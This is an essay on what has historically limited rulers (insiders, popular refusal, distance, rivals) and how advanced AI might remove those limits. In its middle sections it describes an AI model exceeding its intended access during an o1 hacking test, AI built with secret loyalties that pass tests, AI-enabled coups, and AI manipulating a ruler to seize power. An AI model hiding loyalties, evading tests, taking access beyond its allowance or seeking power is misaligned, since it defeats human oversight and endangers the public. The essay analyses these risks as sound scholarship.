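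The categories in the table overlap. Svolik counts Nicolae Ceaușescu's fall in Romania in 1989 as a popular uprising, but it succeeded after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds. If anything, the 68% understates how much rulers depend on their agents. However, the data describe leaders, not regimes. The Soviet Union lasted another 27 years after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, so disloyal insiders often limit how long one person rules without freeing anyone else.

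In Svolik's account, power-sharing is fragile because no court or other independent authority can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies. Their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. But a rebellion may fail, and a failed rebel can expect to die, so when the dictator takes a little more power than they agreed, the allies may let it pass. Each time he gets away with it, the next rebellion becomes less likely to succeed. Most dictators are stopped at some point, but a few gain so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls these established autocrats. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi were all established autocrats, and none was overthrown by his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising removed Qaddafi.

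The insiders who restrain a ruler don't necessarily protect anyone else. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on dictatorships, Kaire (2026) says that leaders who face powerful elites often repress outsiders to reassure those elites. For example, when Mexico's presidents opened the economy, they cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated, because the ruling party's old guard feared losing influence.

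### Loyal or competent

A ruler who fears his subordinates can choose less dangerous ones, but they are often less useful too. The talent that helps a general win battles also helps him organise a coup and judge when it would work. A talented general would also have good prospects under another ruler, while a mediocre one owes his position to his patron and would probably fall with him. Downs argues that loyalty also matters because everyone at the top has to do things that would be embarrassing if they became public, and needs subordinates who will keep quiet.

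Stalin put loyalty ahead of competence in the Red Army while the main danger seemed to be at home, and partly reversed this when the danger came from abroad. In 1937 he had Mikhail Tukhachevsky, his most innovative commander, shot on invented charges of treason, and the purge that followed killed two more of the country's five marshals and thousands of other officers. The two surviving marshals, Kliment Voroshilov and Semyon Budyonny, were his old comrades from the Civil War and much weaker strategists. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, with Voroshilov in charge of defence, it lost some 125,000 men, about five times as many as the Finns. Historians dispute how much of this was due to the purge, since the army was also expanding very fast and had prepared badly for a winter war. In 1940 Stalin replaced Voroshilov and released some imprisoned officers, including Konstantin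 Rokossovsky, who became one of the best Soviet commanders of the war against Germany.

Some subordinates seem to offer both ability and loyalty. Tullock described the "ugly genius", a brilliant official whose personality prevents him from rising alone, which makes him very valuable to an ambitious superior. On a larger scale, medieval Egypt's sultans bought foreign boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, expecting men without local families to be loyal to their master. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took over the country.

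### Replacing the people who might refuse

Soldiers and officials limit a ruler because he needs them. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, so that one person or a very small group could seize a country, even an established democracy, without persuading many others to help. They describe three ways this could happen.

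One route is for a head of state or a military commander to openly replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. He could justify this without revealing a plot, because automated forces and offices might be cheaper and faster than human ones, and he could point to foreign rivals who were automating theirs. Once the systems did most of the work, an illegal order would no longer have to pass through anybody who could refuse it, leak it or go on strike, so an automated army in Bucharest might have kept firing.

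The head of an AI company, or somebody with enough access to its training process, could also make a system secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved properly in every test but acted for them when it mattered. If AI systems were designing their successors by then, they could pass this loyalty on. Only some of a country's military systems would need it, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

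In the last route, a few people inside an AI project or a government might get sole use of systems that were better than any human at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. At first, these systems would replace the experts and advisers the group would otherwise have to recruit. The group could use the systems to gain influence until it was strong enough to take over.

The report proposes several safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties, systems that refuse to help with a coup, and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Most of them would restore the old limit by ensuring that some person or system could still refuse orders. The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than people, and no coup of this kind has happened. But a ruler can gain from AI even without robot soldiers. Kaire notes that Xi Jinping has put oversight of Chinese AI close to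 his own circle, and suspects that the industry is producing a new elite whose success depends on him. Such an elite could give him an alternative to the established one, although Kaire says nobody yet knows the extent of this.

### Machines as agents

A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would exchange one principal-agent problem for another, because AI systems also act for someone who can't check most of what they do. Their developers train them towards goals but can't directly inspect which goals they ended up with.

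The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators should worry more than anyone about an AI system seizing power. In a democracy, the system would have to get past courts, parliaments and newspapers, while in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one suspicious man. Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at night to report that the defence minister is about to assassinate him, and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator believes the algorithm, he becomes its puppet, because it can dispose of anyone who opposes it with another report. If he doesn't, the minister may kill him. Harari compares him to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard from Rome.

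Sejanus was eventually caught and executed because Tiberius had other sources of information. A dictator could likewise run several AI systems and compare their reports. This would work badly if the systems shared a flaw, as they might well if one company had trained them all. It would also help little if he had already got rid of the people who could act on a warning. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. That would make it very easy for a system with its own goals to take power for itself.

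AI systems have already used access that their developers did not mean to give them. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes one case, from a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake let it control the software that ran the test's programs. It then started a new copy of the broken program with a command that printed the text. OpenAI considered this benign troubleshooting of the kind it expects from its models, but also saw key elements of power seeking, because the model had gained extra access to reach a goal that was otherwise impossible.

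The case supports only part of Harari's argument. It shows that a system can pursue the goal it was given by means its developer did not foresee, but not that the system was plotting for itself or would have refused an order to help somebody seize a government. A would-be dictator might tolerate agents that overreach against his enemies. But an agent that gets around one boundary cannot be relied on to guard another, and he would have less opportunity to shut everything down and investigate than a company running a test.

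### What AI loyalty would have to be like

AI systems would remove this limit only if they were loyal to the ruler personally. Systems loyal to the law, the office or their developer could refuse him, or serve whoever held the office next. They would also have to follow what he meant, not only what he said. Machines have an advantage here, because many copies could take an order directly from him, with no chain of officials in between. Even if the order passed through seven layers, a system that kept 99% of the intent at each one would deliver about 93% of it. However, human officers who misread an order tend to do so in different ways, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

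The ruler would need good evidence that AI systems were loyal before he gave up his human guards. Ordinary tests provide little, because a system with a secret loyalty is designed to pass them, and real coups and mutinies are too rare to practise on. Engineers could examine the systems for him, but then he would have to trust the engineers. Anyone who could retrain the systems, change their instructions or cut off their electricity would be in the position generals are in now. The ruler would still face Svolik's problem of power-sharing, though with fewer people, unless AI systems did their jobs too. The systems would then have to stay loyal through every update, and keeping their goals stable for centuries would be harder still.

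A ruler could gain a great deal without fully meeting these conditions. He only needs agents who are less likely to remove him than the people he has now, whose record of loyalty is poor. Partly reliable systems that watched his officers and made a rebellion somewhat less likely to succeed could also let him gain so much power that his allies could no longer stop him. Agents could therefore become less of a limit on rulers long before AI was loyal enough to end that limit entirely. The ruler would still be gambling, because he can use two centuries of coups to estimate how often generals rebel but has no such record for an automated army.

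## Subjects: whether a population can withhold cooperation

Even a ruler whose soldiers and officials all obey him has many more subjects than soldiers. Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man with two eyes and two hands could oppress a whole nation. He answered that the nation lent the tyrant its own eyes and hands. La Boétie argued that people could bring a tyrant down without fighting, just by refusing to serve him, and that he would then topple under his own weight like a statue without its pedestal.

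David Hume (1741) agreed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. But he thought some rulers needed the good opinion of very few people. A sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals as long as he kept his Mamluks on his side. La Boétie had similarly described half a dozen favourites around the tyrant, six hundred people who profited under them, and six thousand more under those. Hannah Arendt (1970) argued in *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler needs police and informers who support him, and that only robot soldiers could change this.

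These writers therefore disagree about whose cooperation a ruler needs. If he needs only his guards, the population can do little to limit him unless it wins over the guards. If he also needs farmers, clerks and taxpayers, the population can in principle bring him down by refusing to work or pay taxes.

The weak point in La Boétie's argument is that people have to stop serving at about the same time. If only one person refuses to pay taxes, that person goes to prison and the tyrant barely notices. Refusal becomes safer and more useful as more people join in, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. A whole country can therefore hate its government and obey it for decades without anyone behaving irrationally.

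### Riots that depend on one person

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when people wait for each other. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group who must join a riot before that person will. Someone with little to lose may have a threshold of zero and start the riot, while a respectable citizen may wait until 80% of the group has joined. Thresholds exist partly because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter in a bigger riot.

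Suppose that 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join in, those two are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

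More generally, let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r(t)$ be the share rioting at time $t$. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next period, so

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just above, nearly everyone does. The average person is equally willing to riot in both crowds.

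A ruler therefore can't judge his safety from how unhappy people are on average. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) compares two groups. In the first, everyone badly wants to act but waits for someone else to throw the first rock. In the second, Granovetter's original crowd, people are much less interested on average, but all of them end up joining.

Thresholds are also hard to observe because people living under a dictatorship hide what they think. *Now Out of Never*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1991), uses this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. In his account, people weigh the risk of speaking out against the discomfort of pretending to support a government they dislike. While most people pretend, neither the government nor its opponents can tell how close the country is to a revolt. When a few speak out and go unpunished,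 others follow, and opposition that looked negligible turns out to be enormous. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it.

Cascade models became popular again after the Arab uprisings of 2011, though Slee (2012) is sceptical of them in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*. Nobody can measure the thresholds in advance, so almost any outcome fits the theory afterwards. The model also takes people's preferences as given, as Granovetter acknowledged, and much of what happened in 1989 changed those preferences. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of eastern Europe. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces held their fire. Two weeks later, more than 200,000 marched. Threshold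 models explain well how a refusal to obey can spread suddenly, but they can't predict how often it will spread or whether it will succeed.

### How often popular campaigns win

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a government, expel a foreign occupier or secede. It classes each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counts it as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. Significant concessions short of the goal count as limited success. Nonviolent campaigns, which used methods such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest, succeeded twice as often as violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 2019 and uses a stricter time limit, under which a campaign must succeed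 within a year of its peak.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent: full success | Violent: full success |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, finished campaigns only | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons for the difference. More people are willing to join a campaign that doesn't ask them to kill anyone, and a government that shoots unarmed people may lose the support of its own side. They estimated that even among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones.

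Their data also suggest that loyal guards are not always enough to keep a ruler in power. When soldiers and police defected on a large scale, a campaign's chances of success more than quadrupled. But large-scale defections occurred in only about 52% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. In the others, governments gave way although their forces had mostly stayed loyal, perhaps because civil servants or business owners had changed sides, which the study did not measure. Campaigns also needed far less than La Boétie's whole nation. Even in the 1990s, when nonviolent campaigns did best, Chenoweth found that the average one involved only 2.7% of the population at its peak.

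These success rates are probably too high. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their list leaves out nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed before anyone recorded them. They took most of their violent campaigns from lists of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so small armed plots are missing too. It is hard to say how much these omissions distort the comparison between the two methods.

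A second problem is that people choose their methods. They may march when a government already looks weak and take up arms when they have no better option, in which case the circumstances would explain some of the success attributed to the method. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after accounting for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. These controls help, but people on the spot know a great deal about their government's weaknesses that a dataset doesn't record.

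The labels are also rough, since about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's larger dataset had a violent fringe. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in non-democracies, so rioters may deserve some of the credit usually given to peaceful protesters. Chenoweth thinks such violence usually harms a campaign, because it makes repression easier to justify and drives supporters away.

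### Why campaigns have become less successful

People started 96 nonviolent campaigns of this kind between 2010 and 2019, far more than in any earlier decade, but a smaller proportion succeeded. The success rate had been as high as 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them, and provoke them into violence before they have broad support, but puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell to 1.3% of the population. Organisers relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes, which do more damage to a government. They also gathered crowds through social media without first building organisations that could negotiate or keep going. More than half of the campaigns had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

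These explanations are hard to separate. If governments plant provocateurs, they cause some of the violence inside movements, and if they can read activists' messages, fewer people will dare to join. Repression has also become more common. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarises Chenoweth's research, governments used some lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2006, up from 80% before, though mass killings became less frequent.

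Chenoweth warns against inferring too much from a regime's apparent strength, because observers often call a government immovable until it falls and then decide it was weak all along. Protesters have also removed governments since the data end, including in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. However, removing a government does not always free its subjects. Egyptians overthrew Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and within three years they had another military ruler.

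### Watching a population by hand

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much work it took to watch a population before computers could do it. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 189,000 informers in a country of around 16 million, or roughly one person in sixty. People had to steam open letters, listen to telephone calls and write reports, which other people then had to read. The files filled more than 100 kilometres of shelves.

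The leadership learned a lot about known dissidents from all this effort, but not when ordinary people would join them. In August 1989 Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, asked his officers whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to start. One of them assured him that it wasn't, because they were there to prevent one. The regime lost control within three months. The Stasi knew who the activists were and could arrest a few hundred of them, but it could not arrest the 70,000 people in the streets of Leipzig.

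In Granovetter's model, secret police work best against the people with the lowest thresholds. If they arrest the person who would have broken the first window, the other 99 don't riot. Informers are much less useful once a crowd has formed. But a government that could recognise every face could wait until the protest was over and then punish people one at a time. Being in a large crowd would still offer some protection, though not anonymity, since even a very well-informed government can't easily imprison a tenth of its workforce.

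### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether automated surveillance prevents unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They identified contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. After unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province), its security agencies bought more of this technology in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

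Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. They had an algorithm search 18 weather measurements for combinations, such as thunder and poor visibility, that predicted unrest in a prefecture, particularly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that usually led to protests had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

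An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no noticeable difference. AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect either, which suggests that the effect came from the police systems and not just from having a modern local government. The statistical evidence is moderate, because the basic estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10% level, although two versions with additional controls reach 5%.

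The study is better evidence about everyday unrest than about revolutions. Most of the events were local, and only about a quarter were protests. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance has been especially intense. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. But large protests start as small ones, so a system that prevents half of the small ones might help a government more than that figure suggests. It might also leave the government less aware of how angry people are, as in Kuran's account of 1989.

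Surveillance also needs fewer people than it used to. The Stasi needed hundreds of thousands of people willing to spy on their neighbours, and any of them could have stopped cooperating. Police departments that bought facial-recognition AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Even so, China's surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns and a few called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police traced some of the participants, reportedly through their phones, and detained them. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within a fortnight, though it had other reasons to, since the virus was already spreading out of control. Still, the protesters had shown that people could act together under very heavy surveillance. In an article on totalitarianism, the careers organisation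 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also help resistance movements share information. Chenoweth thinks the same tools can help the authorities, since a message that reaches a million potential protesters can easily reach the police too.

### What rulers need from the population

Surveillance makes it harder for people to refuse together. Refusing also works only if it hurts the ruler, and that depends on what he needs from them. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three of the crossings. Hospital workers are hard to replace during an epidemic, and a strike by workers the government needed less would probably have achieved less.

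Rulers have usually needed taxes, labour and soldiers from their subjects, and have sometimes had to give them something in return. When Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and parliament agreed to votes for nearly all men in 1909. Many historians see such bargains as an important cause of democracy. However, needing people doesn't always make a ruler treat them better, because dependence gives people leverage only if they can stop working or leave. Slave owners depended on their slaves. The economist Evsey Domar (1970) argued that serfdom tends to arise where labour is scarce, because landowners who can't attract workers have a strong reason to stop them from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it needed the workers who were leaving.

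### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI could end this dependence. If machines could do all human work, the economy would need capital but not labour, and whoever controlled the machines could ignore a strike. Powerful people would no longer need ordinary people and would have less reason to care what happened to them. Drago and Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists see in some oil-rich countries.

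*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society step by step, without anyone planning it and without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI becomes cheaper and better in one role after another, each organisation that replaces people with it is acting sensibly, and those that hold back fall behind. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would gradually have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. Elections could continue, but people would have little bargaining power beyond their votes.

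Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that don't need their subjects' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One of Ross's explanations was that such governments can tax lightly and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say. Another was that they can afford more police. In Equatorial Guinea, which began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s, the ruling family became very rich while most people stayed poor. But Kuwait's rulers share a lot of their oil wealth with citizens, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one.

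The link between oil and dictatorship may also be weaker than it looks. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that they generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that already made dictatorship more likely. If so, the analogy supports the intelligence curse less than it seems to, especially for established democracies.

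In other ways, the analogy understates the danger. Oil replaces tax revenue, but a government with oil still needs soldiers, police and nurses, as well as workers to pump the oil. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut Iran's production from almost six million barrels a day to well under two million, and the Shah fled in January. His government had needed little tax from most Iranians, yet a few tens of thousands of workers could take away most of its income. An economy run entirely by AI would have no workers who could strike in this way.

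The Iranian strike also suggests that partial automation might not weaken everyone's bargaining position. If machines did 95% of the work, the people who did the rest could stop all of it, and their leverage would increase until someone automated their jobs too. But there would be fewer of them, so a government could buy them off or watch them closely, and they might not share everyone else's interests. The intelligence curse fully applies only when a ruler can replace nearly all the people he depends on, including those who repair the machines.

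Reaching that point would take time, and until then people would still have votes, savings and jobs to strike from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans steadily lose power. Voters who saw their jobs disappearing might tax AI heavily, restrict it, or demand a share in owning it. Drago and Laine also expect resistance, because people have often fought attempts to monitor and plan their lives. But people would have to act before they lost most of their leverage, and as in Granovetter's square, each might wait for the others.

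Even a ruler who needed nothing from his subjects might treat them well, out of conviction or because he would give up little by doing so. They would then depend on his goodwill and that of his successors. They could still cause trouble by cutting power lines or attacking data centres, but their position would be much weaker than the one La Boétie imagined, because they would have to attack the ruler instead of just ceasing to serve him. Violent campaigns have usually failed even against governments that still needed human soldiers.

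## Distance and rivals: why no state has ruled the world

No state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a ruler whose soldiers and subjects all obeyed him would, far enough from home, meet people he couldn't beat or couldn't afford to govern. The British Empire came closest by area, with about a quarter of the world's land in the 1920s, but Britain could not have conquered the United States or the Soviet Union. The effects of distance and rivals are hard to separate, because a rival is hardest to beat near its own capital.

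### How strength falls with distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding combined the two in a simple model in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A country is strongest at home, and its strength falls as its forces move away, at a rate he called the loss-of-strength gradient. Boulding reduced the world to two countries on a line, in a diagram that Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, explain. Suppose that country A has strength $H$ at home, country B has strength $K$, they are a distance $s$ apart, and each loses $c$ units of strength per unit of distance. Their forces are then equally strong at a distance from A of

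$$x^* = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{H-K}{2c},$$

and the border should settle near that point. A can defeat B in B's own capital only if $H - K > cs$.

For example, suppose country A has a strength of 100 and country B has 70, their capitals are 2,000 miles apart, and each loses 2 units of strength per hundred miles from home. A's army reaches B's capital with a strength of 60 and loses, so B survives, with a border 1,750 miles from A's capital. If railways halve the loss for both countries, A's army arrives with 80 and wins. Better transport therefore reduces the number of countries that can stay independent, even when every country has it.

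Real strength isn't a single number, but states do seem to respond to the cost of distance. Markowitz (2013), in *Going the Distance*, used data on international disputes from 1870 to 2000 and found that states projected power farther and more often when it became cheaper. Boulding himself came to think that distance was losing its importance, partly because of "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile" (quoted in Military Wiki). Others reply that such changes only weaken the gradient for a time, and that aircraft have not permanently replaced troops stationed nearby. Missiles also can't garrison a city, so increasing their range extends a state's power to destroy much more than its power to govern.

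### A month from Rome to London

The Roman Empire shows how long it could take to cross a large state. It stretched across 33 degrees of latitude and surrounded an inner sea of 2.5 million square kilometres (Scheidel, 2020, *The shape of the Roman world*). The sea helped, because ships were fast when the wind was right. According to Ancient World Magazine, ORBIS, Stanford University's computer model of Roman transport, puts the fastest July journey from Rome to Alexandria at 14 days and the return, against the wind, at 21. Live Science's *New Interactive Map Calculates Travel Times in Ancient Rome* gives 27 days from Rome to London.

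History Skills' *How did people send letters in ancient Rome?* estimates that official couriers averaged about 50 Roman miles a day. The emperor Augustus based his courier service on the Persian one, in which each rider handed the message to the next, but he then had one man make the entire journey. History of Information's *The Cursus publicus* explains that this was slower but allowed the emperor to question the messenger. The messenger could then supply details missing from the letter.

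Armies moved more slowly still, at perhaps 20 miles a day on a good road. On 1 January AD 69, two legions at Mainz refused to renew their oath to the emperor Galba. He heard in roughly nine days, but he had few troops near Rome and the rebels had most of the Rhine army. Galba's own guards killed him within the week. The Rhine army marched on Italy anyway to install its commander, Vitellius, and defeated Galba's successor in the Po valley in April. Because the frontier was too far to defend from Rome, emperors had to keep large armies there under generals who could use them against the emperor.

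In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera tried to estimate how far early rulers could govern from one place. He reports that no empire before about 700 BC exceeded 1.3 million square kilometres. A round empire of that size would extend about 650 kilometres from its centre. A horseman without relays could cover at most 100 kilometres a day, so Taagepera concluded that central control faded when a message took more than about a week. Persia then grew to more than four times the earlier maximum area, which he credits to relay stations and, more importantly, to provincial governors to whom the king could delegate power without losing it for good. This is an inference from a handful of empires, but it fits Rome, which also governed its distant provinces by delegation.

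Mountains, like distance, could protect people from states. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), James C. Scott described the uplands of Southeast Asia and southern China, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres, as a refuge from the rice-growing states in the valleys. A valley king could easily find and tax people who grew rice in permanent fields, but his soldiers struggled in the hills, especially in the rainy season. Scott argued that many hill people descended from people who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery, and that they had chosen a way of life that kept the state away, moving their fields often and planting root crops, which a tax collector would have to dig up.

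The historian Victor Lieberman and others think Scott overstated the state's role in this. People may have farmed this way because it suited the hills, and there are few records of why anyone moved there. Scott thought his account stopped applying around 1950, when states began to reach the uplands with all-weather roads, telephones and aircraft.

### The growth of the largest states

Taagepera used maps in historical atlases to measure the areas of the largest states. The table gives some of his figures as shares of the world's land, which covers 133 million square kilometres excluding Antarctica.

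| Date | Largest state | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 BC | Egypt | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| 750 | The Caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | 26% |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 17% |

The older figures are rough. Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020) compares them with other researchers' estimates and finds that most change by about 50%, up or down. The estimated area of one empire tripled, and that of another fell by six sevenths. Errors this large are still too small to explain a hundredfold increase, but they matter to anyone extending the trend into the future.

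Taagepera did extend it. For this he used an "effective number" of states, which counts large states for more than small ones. If $p_i$ is the share of the world's land held by state $i$, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective number of polities gives larger ones more weight, so four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land count as three. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) estimated that this number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995, and that the trend pointed to a single world state around the year 4000. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) put the date nearer 5000 and consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

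The same data give reasons to doubt any such date. When Taagepera counted people instead of land, he found that the effective number had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100. It was about 5 again after 1800 but rose to 15 by 1995, so humanity was less concentrated under a few governments than in the time of Han China and Rome. Record-breaking empires also often grew by claiming nearly empty land, such as steppe, desert and tundra. Hardly any unclaimed land is left, and Taagepera wrote that further expansion will have to take from someone else.

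### The cost of governing people who differ

States might also stop growing because their inhabitants no longer want the same things. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh these differences against the advantages of size. A large country can spread the cost of an army, a currency or a tax office over more taxpayers, and has a larger internal market. But it usually has to apply one policy to people with different languages, religions and tastes.

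A simplified version of their model places people evenly along a line of length 1. Each government costs $k$, however many people it serves, and each person loses $a$ for every unit of distance from the government, where distance can mean miles or differences in taste. With $N$ equal countries, each governed from its middle, the total cost is

$$Nk + \frac{a}{4N},$$

which is lowest when $N = \sqrt{a/4k}$. If $k$ is 1 and $a$ is 400, the best number of countries is ten. To make one world government the cheapest arrangement, $a$ would have to fall from 400 to below 8, a fiftyfold reduction. Faster transport can reduce the part of $a$ that comes from miles, but it does much less about religion.

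The world may not end up with the best number of countries. Alesina and Spolaore find that voters tend to create too many, since people near a border can gain by seceding and leave others to pay more for the country that remains. Rulers who need to please only a minority of their subjects create too few. A ruler could therefore want a world dictatorship even if it were too large for nearly everyone in it.

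Free trade makes small countries more viable, because they can sell abroad without conquering anyone. The number of independent countries rose from 74 just after the Second World War to more than 190 by the end of the century, while trade barriers fell and European empires broke up. Peace has a similar effect, since a small country that no one threatens has less need for a large army. A world government would find it harder to justify taxes and compromises, because it would have no foreign enemy.

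### Balancing, and the empire Europe never rebuilt

States that fear a stronger neighbour can combine against it. European coalitions stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon, and a larger coalition defeated Hitler. Many scholars of international relations have treated this balancing as close to a law. But William Wohlforth and colleagues looked beyond modern Europe in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) and found that balancing had often failed. In ancient China, the state of Qin faced six major rivals that repeatedly allied against it. Qin bribed some, made separate deals with others, and had conquered them all by 221 BC. Each rival had a reason to let the others do the fighting, much as each person in Granovetter's square waits for someone else to start.

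Balancing worked for unusually long in Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome ruled about four fifths of Europe's people at its height, while no later power held more than about a fifth for long. China, by contrast, repeatedly reunited. Scheidel attributes the difference partly to geography, since Europe has many mountains and peninsulas and lies farther from the steppe, whose horsemen forced China to organise on a large scale. The kingdoms that replaced Rome also let its tax system decay, so no king could easily pay for an army big enough to conquer the others.

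Scheidel thinks this failure made modern economic growth possible. Rival states competed for weapons, trade and skilled people, and anyone whose ideas displeased one ruler could try another. After Portugal turned Columbus down, Spain gave him ships. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, China had no rival government that could send a fleet instead.

One difficulty for Scheidel's argument is that Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialised, and India was divided for much of its history without industrialising first. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead largely because it had convenient coal and access to the Americas. Scheidel can reply that competition sent Europeans to the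 Americas, and that he considers division necessary for the breakthrough but not sufficient. This is hard to test with only one industrial revolution to study. His argument is more convincing on the narrower point that a single authority can stop a line of research everywhere at once, which no ruler on a divided continent can do.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy and an undamaged homeland. If a large technological lead is enough to rule the world, the United States had a good opportunity to do so. Bertrand Russell argued then that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, threatening war if necessary.

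| American aim | Could the United States have compelled it? |
|---|---|
| Destroy Soviet cities | Yes, though it had only about 9 bombs in 1946 and 170 in 1949 |
| Deter an invasion of Western Europe | Probably, but it is unclear that Stalin planned one |
| Keep West Berlin supplied during the Soviet blockade | Yes, but it did so with an airlift |
| Obtain free elections in Poland | Not without a war, because the Soviet army was already there |
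| Prevent a Soviet bomb | Perhaps by war, though it knew little about where the Soviet plants were |
| Occupy and govern the Soviet Union | No, since its armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947 |

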